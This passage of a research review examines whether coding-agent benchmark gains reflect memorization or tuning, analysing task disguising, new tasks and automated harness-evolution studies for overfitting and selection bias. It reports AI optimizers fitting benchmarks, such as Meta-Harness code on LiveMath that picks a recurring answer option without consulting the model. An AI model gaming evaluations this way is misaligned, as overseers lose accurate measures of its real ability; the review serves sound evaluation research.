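Disguising an old task keeps the bug and the tests the same, so the two versions match in difficulty, language and test quality much more closely than old and new issues do. Chen and colleagues disguised tasks from Verified, which lowered scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points. They kept an altered repository only if the tests for the bug still failed and the other tests still passed. When one model reworded an issue, another checked that no requirement was missing. Reviewers also inspected 100 random tasks for each type of change and confirmed that the agent still had equivalent information.

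A drop may still reflect only the loss of familiar names. To attribute it to exposure, researchers need to know how the disguise affects tasks the model has never seen. Chen and colleagues' resolve rates on 110 new tasks could not settle this, but the number of actions is more informative. When the tasks were disguised, GPT-5.4-mini took 76% more actions on Verified but only 8% more on the new tasks. The increase on the new tasks was larger in long-established, widely used projects, which suggests that familiarity with a project matters even when the model cannot have seen the particular fix.

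Chen and colleagues also disguised three repositories in SWE-QA, a benchmark of questions about code. Answering these questions doesn't require a bug fix that a model could have memorized, but GPT-5.4-mini's average score still fell from 70.4 to 65.7 out of 100, mostly because of the new names. DeepSeek-v4-Flash lost only about half a point. For some models, part of the drop on Verified may therefore come from losing familiar names rather than from memorized fixes becoming less useful.

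A better control would be to disguise new issues from Django and SymPy. If scores fell as much as they did on the old issues, the drop on the old issues would mostly reflect knowledge of the projects. If scores did not fall, memory of the old issues and fixes would be the more likely explanation.

### Newly written tasks

Engineers can also write tasks whose solutions have never been public. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a benchmark of 100 such tasks, written by engineers from the freelance network Toptal who know the codebases well. The researchers published 24 tasks and held out the other 76. They compared every task with almost 500,000 records from 93 public datasets and found no duplicates.

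Three models took both this benchmark and V2 of SWE-bench Pro.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | ExpertCrowd-SWE, average score | ExpertCrowd-SWE, runs with full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 46.5% | 8.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 63.7% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 40.0% | 3.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 67.3%. ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit, so the last column is closer to a resolve rate than the average score is. By that measure, the three models' scores fall by 73 to 91 points.

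Lack of exposure is only one of many possible reasons for the low scores. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose final tasks that were difficult for current frontier models, so the low scores are partly a result of that selection. The median reference solution changes 471 lines, while the median request is 148 words long. The tasks cover 11 languages, and some graders give no credit if the agent edits the project's existing tests. Nearly all the codebases are public, so the models probably know much of the surrounding code. A low score therefore shows that a model struggles with large, briefly described changes, but not necessarily that it relied on memory on other benchmarks.

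Scores can differ just as widely between two sets of unseen tasks. DeepSWE, a benchmark that shares its name with the model DeepSWE-preview, has 113 original tasks whose solutions were never merged into the projects. Vrdoljak and colleagues cite DeepSWE scores between 71.4% and 72.3% for four models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32.5% on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Exposure to the solutions is unlikely to explain this gap of about 39 points.

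The ranking changes too. Claude Fable 5.1 is two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on V2 and 17 points behind it on ExpertCrowd-SWE. This is consistent with Fable having memorized more of the old fixes, but both models were near the ceiling on V2, and they ran in different harnesses and at a different effort level on each benchmark.

The split between public and held-out tasks should eventually allow a cleaner test of exposure and tuning. Both groups went through the same process, so if they are equally hard and a future model does better only on the public tasks, exposure or tuning is the likely reason. With only 24 public tasks, the test will miss small effects. If scores vary between tasks as much as they do for Claude Opus 5.5, the gap between the groups would have to exceed about 11 points to be distinguishable from chance.

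## Reports that tune and score an agent on the same tasks

Many developers publish which tasks they used to tune a model's harness, so outsiders can often check this, though they can rarely find out what the model saw in training. Three reports from 2025 and 2026 describe systems in which a model rewrites a coding agent's harness automatically. Each report includes a headline result measured on the same tasks that guided the rewriting. The agents improved on those tasks, two of them by 30 points or more. The reports differ in how much evidence they give about performance on other tasks.

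### The harness-evolution loop

In harness evolution, a model takes over the work that SWE-agent's developers did by hand. A typical loop has five steps:

1. Run the current harness on a set of tasks and score it with the hidden tests.
2. Save its code, its score and a full record of each attempt.
3. Let a coding model read these files, look for the causes of the failures and write a new harness.
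4. Check that the new harness runs, score it on the same tasks, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Keep the harness with the highest score.

The tasks influence the outcome in steps 3 and 5. In step 3, the model bases its edits on failures on these tasks, so the edits may suit these tasks better than others. In step 5, selection bias raises the winner's score. Rerunning the winner on the same tasks corrects only for run-to-run luck, so measuring any special fit to them requires tasks not used in the loop.

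### Meta-Harness on Terminal-Bench 2

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, for the rewriting. It could open the code, scores and logs of every earlier candidate, and it read a median of 82 files before each proposal. Lee and colleagues consider this access the main advantage of their system over earlier ones, which passed on only scores or short summaries. The access also gives the rewriting model a lot of information about the scored tasks.

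Lee and colleagues tried the system on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. The search started from two open harnesses, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA, and tried ten candidates. They reported in a later workshop version that it took about two days and cost about $700.

The first six candidates all scored below Terminus-KIRA. The first two included instructions to clean up at the end of a task, and according to the rewriting model, these made the agent delete things it still needed. The seventh candidate left the existing control code alone and won. Before the model's first turn, it runs one shell command that lists the working directory, the contents of the folder `/app`, the installed programming languages and package managers, and the available memory. It then adds the output to the prompt. This takes about 80 lines of code and saves the two to four turns the agent usually needs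 to find this information.

With Claude Opus 4.6, the winning harness scored 76.4% (68 tasks), compared with 74.7% (an average of 66.5 tasks) for Terminus-KIRA on the public leaderboard. Two identical runs on this benchmark can easily differ by more than this gap of 1.5 tasks. Judging by the run-to-run variation on similar benchmarks, the difference would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points even if both scores averaged five runs. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap was 3.9 points, or 3.5 tasks.

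Lee and colleagues report gains over Terminus-KIRA on seven tasks, which need specialised software such as bioinformatics libraries or chess engines. A list of installed software would plausibly help with these tasks. But the total score rose by the equivalent of only one and a half tasks, so either the seven gains were partial or the agent did worse on other tasks.

Selection bias could account for the whole lead. For ten candidates fixed in advance and scored on 89 tasks, the general upper limit on this bias is 11 points. The true figure is probably far lower for such similar candidates, but 1.7 points would erase the lead. The count of ten also understates how often the tasks guided the design. In the tenth round, the rewriting model's output referred to a lesson from a separate, earlier search, where leaving service files in place had supposedly added 18 points. The developers of Terminus-KIRA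 had also already tuned their harness by hand on Terminal-Bench.

Lee and colleagues ran two other experiments, on text classification and olympiad mathematics, and kept separate test sets for both.

| Experiment | Candidates | Search tasks | Tasks behind the reported score | Comparison | Chosen harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 10 | 89 tasks | The same 89 | Terminus-KIRA, 74.7% | 76.4% |
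| Text classification | 40 | Examples from three datasets | Other examples from the same datasets | Best hand-designed harness, 40.9% | 48.6% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 109 | 250 problems | 200 other problems | Best standard retrieval method, 38.1% | 38.8% |

In the text experiment, the best candidate scored 56.7% on the search examples, while the chosen harness scored 48.6% on the test examples. If Lee and colleagues had reported this experiment the way they reported Terminal-Bench, the published score would have been about eight points higher. Part of that difference may be because the test examples were harder. The improvement was real, since the chosen harness still beat the best hand-designed one by 7.7 points on the test examples. On nine new datasets, it led by 2.9 points.

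The mathematics harness finds solved problems and shows them to the model as examples. Lee and colleagues emphasise its average gain of 4.7 points over using no examples. They measured this on five models, four of which were not used in the search. The gain over the best standard retrieval method was only 0.7 points.

### The case for using one set of tasks

Lee and colleagues state that they searched and scored on the same 89 tasks. They treat the benchmark as a "discovery problem", where the aim is to find a harness that does better on a hard benchmark that many teams compete on. In a typical discovery problem, such as finding a faster program for a fixed calculation, the solution is useful in itself and anyone can check it. Terminal-Bench tasks, however, are exercises with known solutions. A harness that solves 68 of them is useful mainly if it also helps with other work, and a score on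 the tasks used in the search cannot establish that. They accept that their harness is specialised to the benchmark, but point out that finishing long, difficult tasks from a single instruction is a core capability.

Meta-Harness also calls tuning and scoring on the same tasks standard practice, and cites three other teams, including Terminus-KIRA's, that have publicly described tuning repeatedly on Terminal-Bench. This is a fair point about the leaderboard, because a team that held tasks back would be at a disadvantage against rivals that had tuned on all of them. But the leaderboard does not show how much tuning each team did, and Meta-Harness added its own search to a harness that people had already tuned. Bias in other teams' scores also does not make Meta-Harness's score a better estimate of performance on new tasks.

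Cost is a better reason for not splitting the tasks. Lee and colleagues argue that the benchmark is so small and expensive that a split would seriously weaken the search. If the search used only 45 of the 89 tasks, each candidate's score would be about 40% noisier. A final test on the other 44 would have a standard error of more than six points, far too large to confirm a gain of 1.7 points.

An alternative would have been to run two searches, one on each half of the tasks, and score each winner on the other half. With ten candidates per search, this would take about as much compute as the original search and give every task a held-out result. It would evaluate the search method rather than one particular harness, but the search method is the paper's main subject.

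The search may have used only part of the benchmark. Lee and colleagues quote scores of 64.4% for Terminus-KIRA and 58.9%, 57.8% and 63.3% for the first three candidates. These scores match 58, 53, 52 and 57 successes in 90 attempts, which could mean 45 tasks run twice or 30 run three times. None of them matches one or two complete runs of 89 tasks. SkillsMP's *meta-harness-terminal-bench-2*, a third-party copy of an instruction file from the released code, also describes scoring on a "hard split" of the benchmark, by default twice per task. If the published search worked this way, reporting the winner's results separately on the remaining tasks would have shown, without further runs, how much of its gain carried over to tasks not used in the search.

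Finally, Lee and colleagues inspected the evolved harnesses and ran automatic searches for strings that belong to particular tasks. This audit is sensible, because the rewriting model reads full logs and could copy a file name or an answer into the code. But it can't detect a general rule that happens to suit several of the 89 tasks. For example, the winning harness lists the contents of `/app`, presumably because Terminal-Bench keeps its files there. That line mentions no task, but it may be useless on a benchmark that keeps its files elsewhere. SWE-agent's check for four-space indentation would have passed this audit too. An audit also can't detect a harness that won by chance, because its code contains nothing suspicious.

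Lee and colleagues argue that overfitting is easier to spot in code than in a model's weights, because a reader can see a long chain of special cases. That is true of crude overfitting, but a single well-written instruction can also be specific to one benchmark.

### SICA

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, an agent that edits its own code. In each round, the best version so far reads the results of all earlier versions and writes the next one. Each version's score is half benchmark success, a quarter cost and a quarter speed. The benchmarks were a fixed random sample of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 50 competition-style programming problems, and two sets of exercises in editing files and finding definitions.

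SICA's resolve rate on the 50 Verified tasks rose from 17% to 53% over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000 in total. SICA also used results on these same tasks to help choose the editor in each round, and the editor studied those results. Robeyns and colleagues report no score on held-out tasks.

The 53% is also the highest of 16 scores that varied widely. The last four versions scored 44%, 27%, 53% and 51%. The last seven averaged 45%, which is probably a better estimate of SICA's level on these tasks. Random variation between runs cannot explain a rise from 17% to 45%, but part of the rise may be specific to the 50 tasks. The other 450 Verified tasks could have been used to check this. At the best version's average of $2.20 per problem, that would have cost about $1,000, although SWE-bench tasks probably cost more than average.

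The experimental conditions also made the gain look larger. Robeyns and colleagues stopped each attempt after five minutes, and the first version could change a file only by rewriting it completely. The time limit probably lowered the starting score, as they acknowledge, which left more room for improvement. They also acknowledge that much of the early improvement came from faster editing, and suggest that a tool SICA wrote for finding definitions may have exploited the fact that most of the benchmark code was in Python.

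### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes its own code only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with benchmark tests. Its system keeps every working version of the agent and can build on any of them, but it chooses versions with high scores and few descendants more often. For each edit, a separate model reads the log and hidden tests from a task the agent failed and suggests one general improvement. The agent then adds that improvement to its own code.

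On SWE-bench, the system made 80 edits and tested the resulting versions in stages. Each version first tried 10 Verified tasks, and those that could still edit code tried 50 more. A version that solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked in the top two tried another 140. The best score on these subsets rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, but all of the subsets were also used to select the winner. According to *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), the 50-task stage consists of 25 Django and 25 Sphinx tasks, so tasks from two projects largely determined which versions advanced.

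The paper's abstract presents this as a gain on SWE-bench and does not mention subsets. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, marks the headline gains of both SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine as subset results, but its table does not indicate that the same subsets guided the search.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in several languages. They used a random 50 exercises for selection, then ran the first and best agents on the full benchmark. The last column below gives estimated scores on the other 175 exercises, assuming that each agent solved as many of the 50 in the full run as it had during selection.

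| Agent | 50 selection tasks | Full benchmark | Other 175 tasks (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| Best | 38.0% | 30.7% | 28.6% |

The first agent did equally well on both groups, so the groups seem about equally hard. The best agent scored about nine points higher on the tasks used to select it. Its apparent gain over the first agent was 24 points on those tasks and about 14 on the others. With only 50 selection tasks, the nine-point difference is uncertain by seven or eight points, but its direction is consistent with selection bias. Zhang and colleagues used the lower figure, 30.7%, in their abstract. They did not run a similar check on the 300 Verified tasks outside their subsets.

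They did test whether the improvements transfer to other models and benchmarks.

| Agent evolved on | Tested with | Tested on | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | SWE-bench, 200 tasks | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench, 200 tasks | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Polyglot | 35.6% | 36.8% |
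| SWE-bench | Original setup | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Original setup | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The first two rows show that the SWE-bench agent also helps other models, but the tasks were not new. On Polyglot, changing the model removed almost all of the benefit. The evolved agent solved only about three more exercises than the initial agent, which suggests that much of the original gain was specific to o3-mini, the model used in that search. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless cite these results as evidence that the improvements generalize across models.

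The last two rows are true held-out tests, because each agent was scored on a benchmark that its search had not used. The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. In a further experiment, an agent evolved only on Python exercises also did much better than the first agent in other languages.

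These results are good evidence that the search found some generally useful improvements. The first agent could only view or overwrite whole files. The search added tools for viewing selected lines and replacing short pieces of text, and these tools help with almost any code. A mature harness such as Terminus-KIRA has fewer basic improvements left to find, so a search that starts from one may depend more on details of the benchmark.

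The model that suggested improvements saw the hidden tests, so Zhang and colleagues also inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign that the agent had memorized particular tests. Like the string audit for Meta-Harness, this inspection can rule out copied answers but not a more general fit to the selection tasks.

### When a same-task score is enough

Sometimes only the tasks used for tuning matter. Suppose a company has 89 old programs to convert to a new language. If a search finds a harness that converts 68 of them instead of 66, the company has two fewer to convert by hand, whether or not the harness would work elsewhere. A same-task score is also fine as a leaderboard record, as long as readers do not take it as a forecast for other tasks.

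Showing that a harness is better in general requires testing it on tasks that were not used to tune it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) criticises Meta-Harness and similar work for breaking the usual separation between training and test data. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced Meta-Harness and found that its score rose on the tuning tasks but fell on DeepSWE, a different benchmark.

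In the workshop version of *Meta-Harness*, Lee and colleagues no longer call the practice standard, and they describe the Terminal-Bench result as "automated benchmark adaptation, not as an independent generalization estimate". The abstract of a version for the machine learning conference ICML draws a broader conclusion from all three experiments, suggesting that building more reliable agents "in the wild" may require this kind of search over the harness. The text and mathematics experiments give that idea some support on held-out data, but neither involves an agent that writes software or works on a command line.

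## Experiments that separate tuning tasks from test tasks

Five papers from July to October 2026 describe experiments that evolve a harness on one set of tasks and test it on another. In some experiments the improvement disappears on the held-out tasks, and in others a gain of eight to ten percentage points remains. Some test sets are small (one has 18 tasks and another has 34), so those experiments could easily have missed a gain of several points.

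### No gain on 34 Terminal-Bench tasks

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang and colleagues split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revision that repaired 28 tasks, into 45 for training, 10 for validation and 34 for testing. They evolved the harness with Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), in which a model works out why runs failed and then edits the agent's prompts, tools and memory. AHE normally also looks up harnesses that other people have tuned for the same benchmark, but Wang and colleagues switched this off so that any gain had to come from feedback on the training tasks.

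They started from a harness with only a shell tool, ran five rounds with each of three models, and used the validation tasks to choose which version to test.

| Model | Original harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% |

Each score averages two runs, with 68 attempts in total, so one attempt changes the score by about 1.5 points. The changes amount to roughly one more success for Opus 4.6, none for GPT-5.4 and one fewer for GPT-5.4 mini.

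An experiment of this size can only detect large effects. If 11.5% of task results change between identical runs, as in the *WatchPoint* tests on web development, the difference between two harnesses has a standard error of about 4 points for one model and 2.4 points for the average of three. A true average gain or loss of four or five points would be compatible with the flat result. The sampling of the 34 tasks adds more uncertainty. The choice of version was also unreliable, because one task in a ten-task validation set moves the score by ten points in a single run, so the search may have found a better harness and discarded it.

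Wang and colleagues conclude that the method is prone to severe overfitting, especially with weaker models. Supporting that conclusion would require a clear gain on the training tasks that disappears on the test tasks, but they report only test scores for this split. They compare those scores with an experiment in which AHE evolved and scored the harness on all 89 tasks. The average single-attempt score in that experiment rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. By the same calculation, this 2.1-point gain has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so it is hard to distinguish from zero. The gain for GPT-5.4 mini, the weakest model, was only half a point.

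A longer search gives a stronger hint of overfitting. After ten rounds instead of five, Opus 4.6 gained 5.1 points on the shared tasks and lost 0.3 points on the held-out ones. The difference between these two results is still only about one standard error. The results therefore show no detectable gain on new tasks, but they do not establish that AHE severely overfitted.

AHE's edits also give little support for the charge. They mostly added general advice and checks, such as producing the required files early, copying fragile data before changing it, and blocking the agent from finishing while files are missing. Wang and colleagues do describe many edits that simply record a known fix, including one that puts facts about a particular dataset into the prompt, but those come from a different method in the same paper. That method revises the harness separately for each task and is meant to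 memorize the task.

### Repeated attempts as a rival explanation

Harness evolution runs every task several times, which solves more tasks than a single attempt even if the harness never changes. Wang and colleagues therefore also gave simpler methods five attempts per task. The table shows averages over the three models on all 89 tasks.

| Method | Without tests | With tests, single attempt | With tests, at least one success in five |
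|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | – | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| One harness evolved on all tasks | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness revised separately for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

Without tests, the model had to evaluate its own work. In that setting, choosing among five independent attempts raised the score by about four points, while the evolved harness did slightly worse than the original.

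When tests are available, Wang and colleagues compare 69.7% for the evolved harness with 82.0% for sampling five attempts and keeping one that passes. This makes evolution look worse than it is, because 69.7% is the score for a single attempt, while 82.0% is the share of tasks solved in any of five. Evolution solves 79.0% of tasks in at least one round, which is the comparable figure. The remaining three-point gap comes from GPT-5.4 mini, where evolution trails by 9.5 points. With the other two models, the methods score within about two points of each other.

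The 82.0% also depends on using the hidden tests to choose the answer, and someone with a new bug does not have those tests. A user must pay for five attempts on every new task, whereas an evolved harness, if it works, costs nothing extra after the search. Still, the comparison weakens any claim that a higher score after a search must come from better harness design.

Wang and colleagues offer several other explanations for the flat result, none of which requires overfitting. A shell and a short prompt may already be enough for most Terminal-Bench tasks that current models can solve, and the remaining failures may come from the model's limits. The models may also have been trained for this benchmark, or may not yet be good enough at rewriting a whole harness.

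Models scored much higher on the 25 public puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 when they could rewrite their harness while playing. Claude Opus 4.8's average score rose from 43.3 with a fixed harness to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Much of the improvement came from small tools that the models wrote, for example to compare two frames. But each game had its own harness, and the reported score was the best of the run. The results show that a model can adapt a harness to the task it is working on, but they don't show that the adapted harness helps with other tasks.

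### Larger gains with 450 test tasks

*Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger test set. It drew 50 tasks at random from SWE-bench Verified for evolution and kept the other 450 for testing. Its method, HarnessCompass, changes the usual loop in three ways.

- A rule in the editing model's instructions bans any edit that mentions a particular task, test or function, or that reacts to words found only in certain tasks. The editing model must ask itself whether the change would help with a library it has never seen.
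- After a failed run, the agent reports where the harness got in its way, once before and once after learning that it failed. The system discards complaints that the log does not support.
- Each round develops two versions of the harness, one with changes to executable code and one with changes to written guidance. The system keeps the better version and adds the useful edits from the other.

The comparison uses GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning switched off, and both methods start from a harness with only a shell.

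| Harness | 50 evolution tasks | 450 held-out tasks | Gain on evolution tasks | Gain on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.0% | 51.6% | – | – |
| AHE, 20 rounds | 63.0% | 54.7% | 9.0 points | 3.1 points |
| HarnessCompass, 5 rounds | 66.0% | 60.4% | 12.0 points | 8.8 points |

AHE kept about a third of its gain on the held-out tasks, and HarnessCompass kept almost three quarters. If two harnesses have different outcomes on a fifth of the tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2 points on the 450 held-out tasks and 6 points on the 50 evolution tasks. HarnessCompass's 8.8-point held-out gain is therefore much larger than chance would explain, but AHE's 3.1-point gain could be luck. The drop in gain from the evolution tasks to the held-out tasks is inconclusive for both methods because the scores on the evolution tasks are so noisy.

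Zhang and colleagues also added the three parts of HarnessCompass one at a time.

| Version | 50 evolution tasks | 450 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against task-specific edits | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| Rule and agent feedback | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| Rule, feedback and separate development | 66.0% | 60.4% |

The version that added the agent's feedback scored 4 points higher on the evolution tasks but 2.6 points lower on the held-out tasks. A developer who saw only the evolution tasks would have kept this change. The last two versions have the same score on the evolution tasks but differ by 4.6 points on the held-out tasks. However, each row is a separate search, and two searches with the same method can also end up several points apart, so the listed parts may not account for all of the differences.

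The people who designed HarnessCompass could see the 450 tasks that were hidden from the search. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they settled on the final design before seeing these results. If they chose it because it had the highest held-out score, the 60.4% includes some selection bias, although the bias can only be small with three versions and 450 tasks.

They also ran the finished harness with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in the search. The score rose from 68.0% to 76.0% on the evolution tasks and from 70.2% to 73.6% on the held-out tasks. Lucky runs during the search cannot explain the larger gain on the evolution tasks, because those runs used a different model. The harness may suit those 50 tasks in particular, but the difference between the gains is only two or three tasks.

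### Newer issues and other languages

A random split of SWE-bench Verified puts tasks from the same 12 repositories in both the tuning and test sets. In *VERSE*, Wang and colleagues used the monthly releases of SWE-rebench to make the test tasks newer than the tuning tasks.

| Set | Tasks | Source | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 110 | January 2025 to February 2026, Python | Finding failures and trying edits |
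| Validation | 50 | Same pool as training | Feedback and choice of version |
| First test | 108 | March 2026, Python | Final score |
| Second test | 107 | July 2026, five languages | Final score |

The first test set was fixed before any method was developed, and it shares no repository with the training or validation tasks. The second test includes 87 tasks in Go, Java, Rust or TypeScript.

The optimizing model can read everything about the training tasks. After each round, it receives only a short summary of the validation results, with its accuracy so far, the IDs of up to 30 tasks whose result changed, whether each change held on a second run, and how often its code caused errors. It has no access to the validation tasks' issue texts, tests or agent logs. The summary can show that an edit broke task 17 but not what the task was about, so the model cannot easily write a fix for that specific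 task.

VERSE gives existing harness optimizers tools to test a draft edit on training tasks before submitting it, replay a recorded failure, and change one step of a run to see whether that step caused the failure. The full version also lets the optimizer rewrite its own prompts, notes and tools between rounds. Wang and colleagues reimplemented four published optimizers under the same rules and ran each one alone, with the testing tools, and with full VERSE. The original harness scored 34.0% on the first test and 27.4% on the second.

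| Optimizer | First test: alone | Tools only | Full VERSE | Second test: alone | Tools only | Full VERSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 39.2% | 34.6% | 42.3% | 28.7% | 28.4% | 37.7% |
| AHE | 34.0% | 38.0% | 35.2% | 26.2% | 35.5% | 30.2% |
| Self-Harness | 29.6% | 40.1% | 34.9% | 29.3% | 31.8% | 30.2% |
| HarnessX | 32.7% | 38.9% | 35.8% | 27.4% | 27.1% | 37.7% |
| Average | 33.9% | 37.9% | 37.0% | 27.9% | 30.7% | 34.0% |

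On average, the four optimizers alone gained nothing on the Python tasks and half a point on the multi-language tasks. Meta-Harness did gain 5.2 points on the Python tasks, but only 1.2 on the multi-language tasks. Full VERSE gained 3.1 points on the Python tasks and 6.5 on the multi-language tasks, so its improvements do not seem to depend on Python. The case for letting the optimizer rewrite itself is weaker. It helped on the multi-language tasks, but on the Python tasks the tools alone did slightly better on average.

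The individual entries in the table are noisy because each comes from a single search, and the published standard errors cover only repeated tests of the finished harness. The unchanged original harness scored 34.0%, 32.7% and 31.8% in three separate evaluations on the first test, each averaging three runs. Wang and colleagues repeated the searches three times in a second set of experiments, with a small commercial model as the agent. The harnesses that HarnessX chose scored 26.5%, 27.8% and 30.9%, compared with 28.7% for the original harness. With VERSE added to HarnessX, the harnesses from three searches scored between 32.4% and 33.0%, which is better evidence for a real gain than any single entry in the table.

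VERSE's searches also took 1.3 to 2.5 times as long as those of the optimizers alone, though the testing tools accounted for at most 7% of the agent's runs.

The search logs suggest that evolution often achieves little because its edits break almost as many tasks as they fix. Over 18 searches, the edits fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134, counting only changes that held on a second run. With each edit, the optimizer also listed the failing training tasks it predicted the edit would fix, and only about one in ten of these passed in the next round. A harness can therefore collect many sensible edits and hardly improve, even without overfitting.

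### Dividing a gain into three parts

A held-out score shows whether a gain carries over, but not where it came from. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, introduced a method for splitting the gain on the search tasks into three parts. It needs two extra versions of the system. One is the original harness with as much computation as the evolved harness uses, for example through additional attempts. The other is the evolved harness with its shortcuts disabled. An AI agent looks for shortcuts in the code and prompts, such as fixed answers or rules fitted to the benchmark's statistics, and a person reviews its findings. The parts are:

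- extra computation = score of the original harness with the larger budget − score of the original harness;
- overfitting = score of the evolved harness − its score with the shortcuts disabled;
- possible generalizable improvement = score of the evolved harness with the shortcuts disabled − score of the original harness with the larger budget.

In one experiment, Meta-Harness evolved a harness for the small model Qwen3-4B on 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the score rose by 27.1 points, or 13 tasks. The new harness made 1.44 times as many model calls. Giving the original harness three attempts instead of two accounted for three of the 13 tasks. The new harness also warned the agent when its patch grew beyond limits such as 12 added lines, because successful patches in the search had been short. Disabling this warning reduced the gain by another three tasks. The remaining seven may reflect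 real improvement, and one likely source is a message telling the agent that its edit had not changed any file.

Ding and colleagues found statistically significant gains in 21 of 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolution method. On average, overfitting explained 54% of these gains and extra computation 14%. These averages are a poor guide to coding agents, because most of the overfitting was in a household simulation and a mathematics test, and the results for SWE-bench look quite different.

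| Method and model | Gain on 48 search tasks | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder | Result on 50 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness, Qwen3-4B | 27.1 points | 23% | 23% | 54% | Better than original |
| Meta-Harness, Qwen3-30B | 33.3 points | 0% | 6% | 94% | Better than original |
| Meta-Harness, Qwen3.6-27B | 8.3 points | 0% | 0% | 100% | Worse than original |
| Meta-Harness, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 12.5 points | 0% | 0% | 100% | Worse than original |
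| SkillOpt, Qwen3-4B | 10.4 points | 0% | 0% | 100% | Not worse than original |

SkillOpt, which edits only a file of written instructions, and AHE were each also tested with one stronger model. Neither improved results on the search tasks.

In two of the five cases, the method classified the whole gain as possible improvement, but the harness did worse than the original on new tasks. Ding and colleagues treat the remainder as an upper limit because the audit can miss shortcuts. Selection bias is another likely cause, because points won by luck also end up in the remainder, and the significance test does not correct for picking the best of many candidates. The two gains that vanished were only four and six tasks, small enough for luck to matter.

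### A shortcut on both sides of the split

The held-out score on LiveMath, the mathematics test, was misleading. In 21 of its 35 search questions, one answer option states that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. This option was right all 21 times. Meta-Harness, SkillOpt and AHE all found the pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code that picks the option without calling the model, and the other two added a preference for it to the agent's instructions.

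The same option appears in 53 of the 124 test questions, and again it is always right. With the smallest model, the Meta-Harness version answered all 53 correctly but only 22 of the other 71 (31%), so its overall test score was about 60%. Separating the tuning questions from the test questions did not reveal the problem, because whoever wrote them had used the same pattern throughout.

Something similar could happen on SWE-bench. The warning about long patches should also help on held-out tasks from Verified, where most fixes are short too, so a random split cannot reveal this kind of fit, however many tasks it holds out. The warning would probably hurt performance on SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix is 107 lines.

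### The peak score and the chosen version

Validation tasks are supposed to keep developers from reporting a peak score that was reached by luck. In *MemoHarness*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that stores diagnoses of its earlier runs and uses them to adapt its harness to each new task. They split Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks 80/20, which left 18 for the final evaluation. The score rose from 72.2% to a peak of 83.3% in the fourth round, but the version chosen by validation scored 80.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, the score rose from 90.0% to 100% in the third round, and the chosen version scored 96.7%.

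Huang and colleagues rightly report the lower scores, because the peak includes selection bias. Reporting the peak would have increased the Terminal-Bench gain from 8.4 points to 11.1. The chosen version's score avoids this bias if the team used other tasks to choose it. The paper doesn't make this entirely clear, because it describes only the two-way split and does not specify a separate validation set. Its formal rule selects the version with the best average on the search tasks. If the team followed that rule, the 18 tasks are a proper test, but if "validation" included any of them, the 80.6% is biased too.

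The starting version solved 13 of the 18 tasks, the peak version 15, and the chosen version an average of 14.5. With so few tasks, these differences don't support much of a conclusion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they give no confidence intervals.

Choosing a version by its validation score helps in many searches but not in all. Ding and colleagues compared this method with choosing by search score in 16 Meta-Harness searches. It raised the held-out score in 10 and lowered it in 6, with an average improvement of 8.5 points on SWE-bench. In 15 of 18 VERSE searches, the version chosen by validation did at least as well on the Python test as the final version. However, results on a validation set of 24 or 50 tasks are noisy, and half of the changes that the VERSE team checked did not recur on a second run.

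### Where gains survive a split

AHE offers the most direct comparison between the studies, because several teams tested it on held-out tasks.

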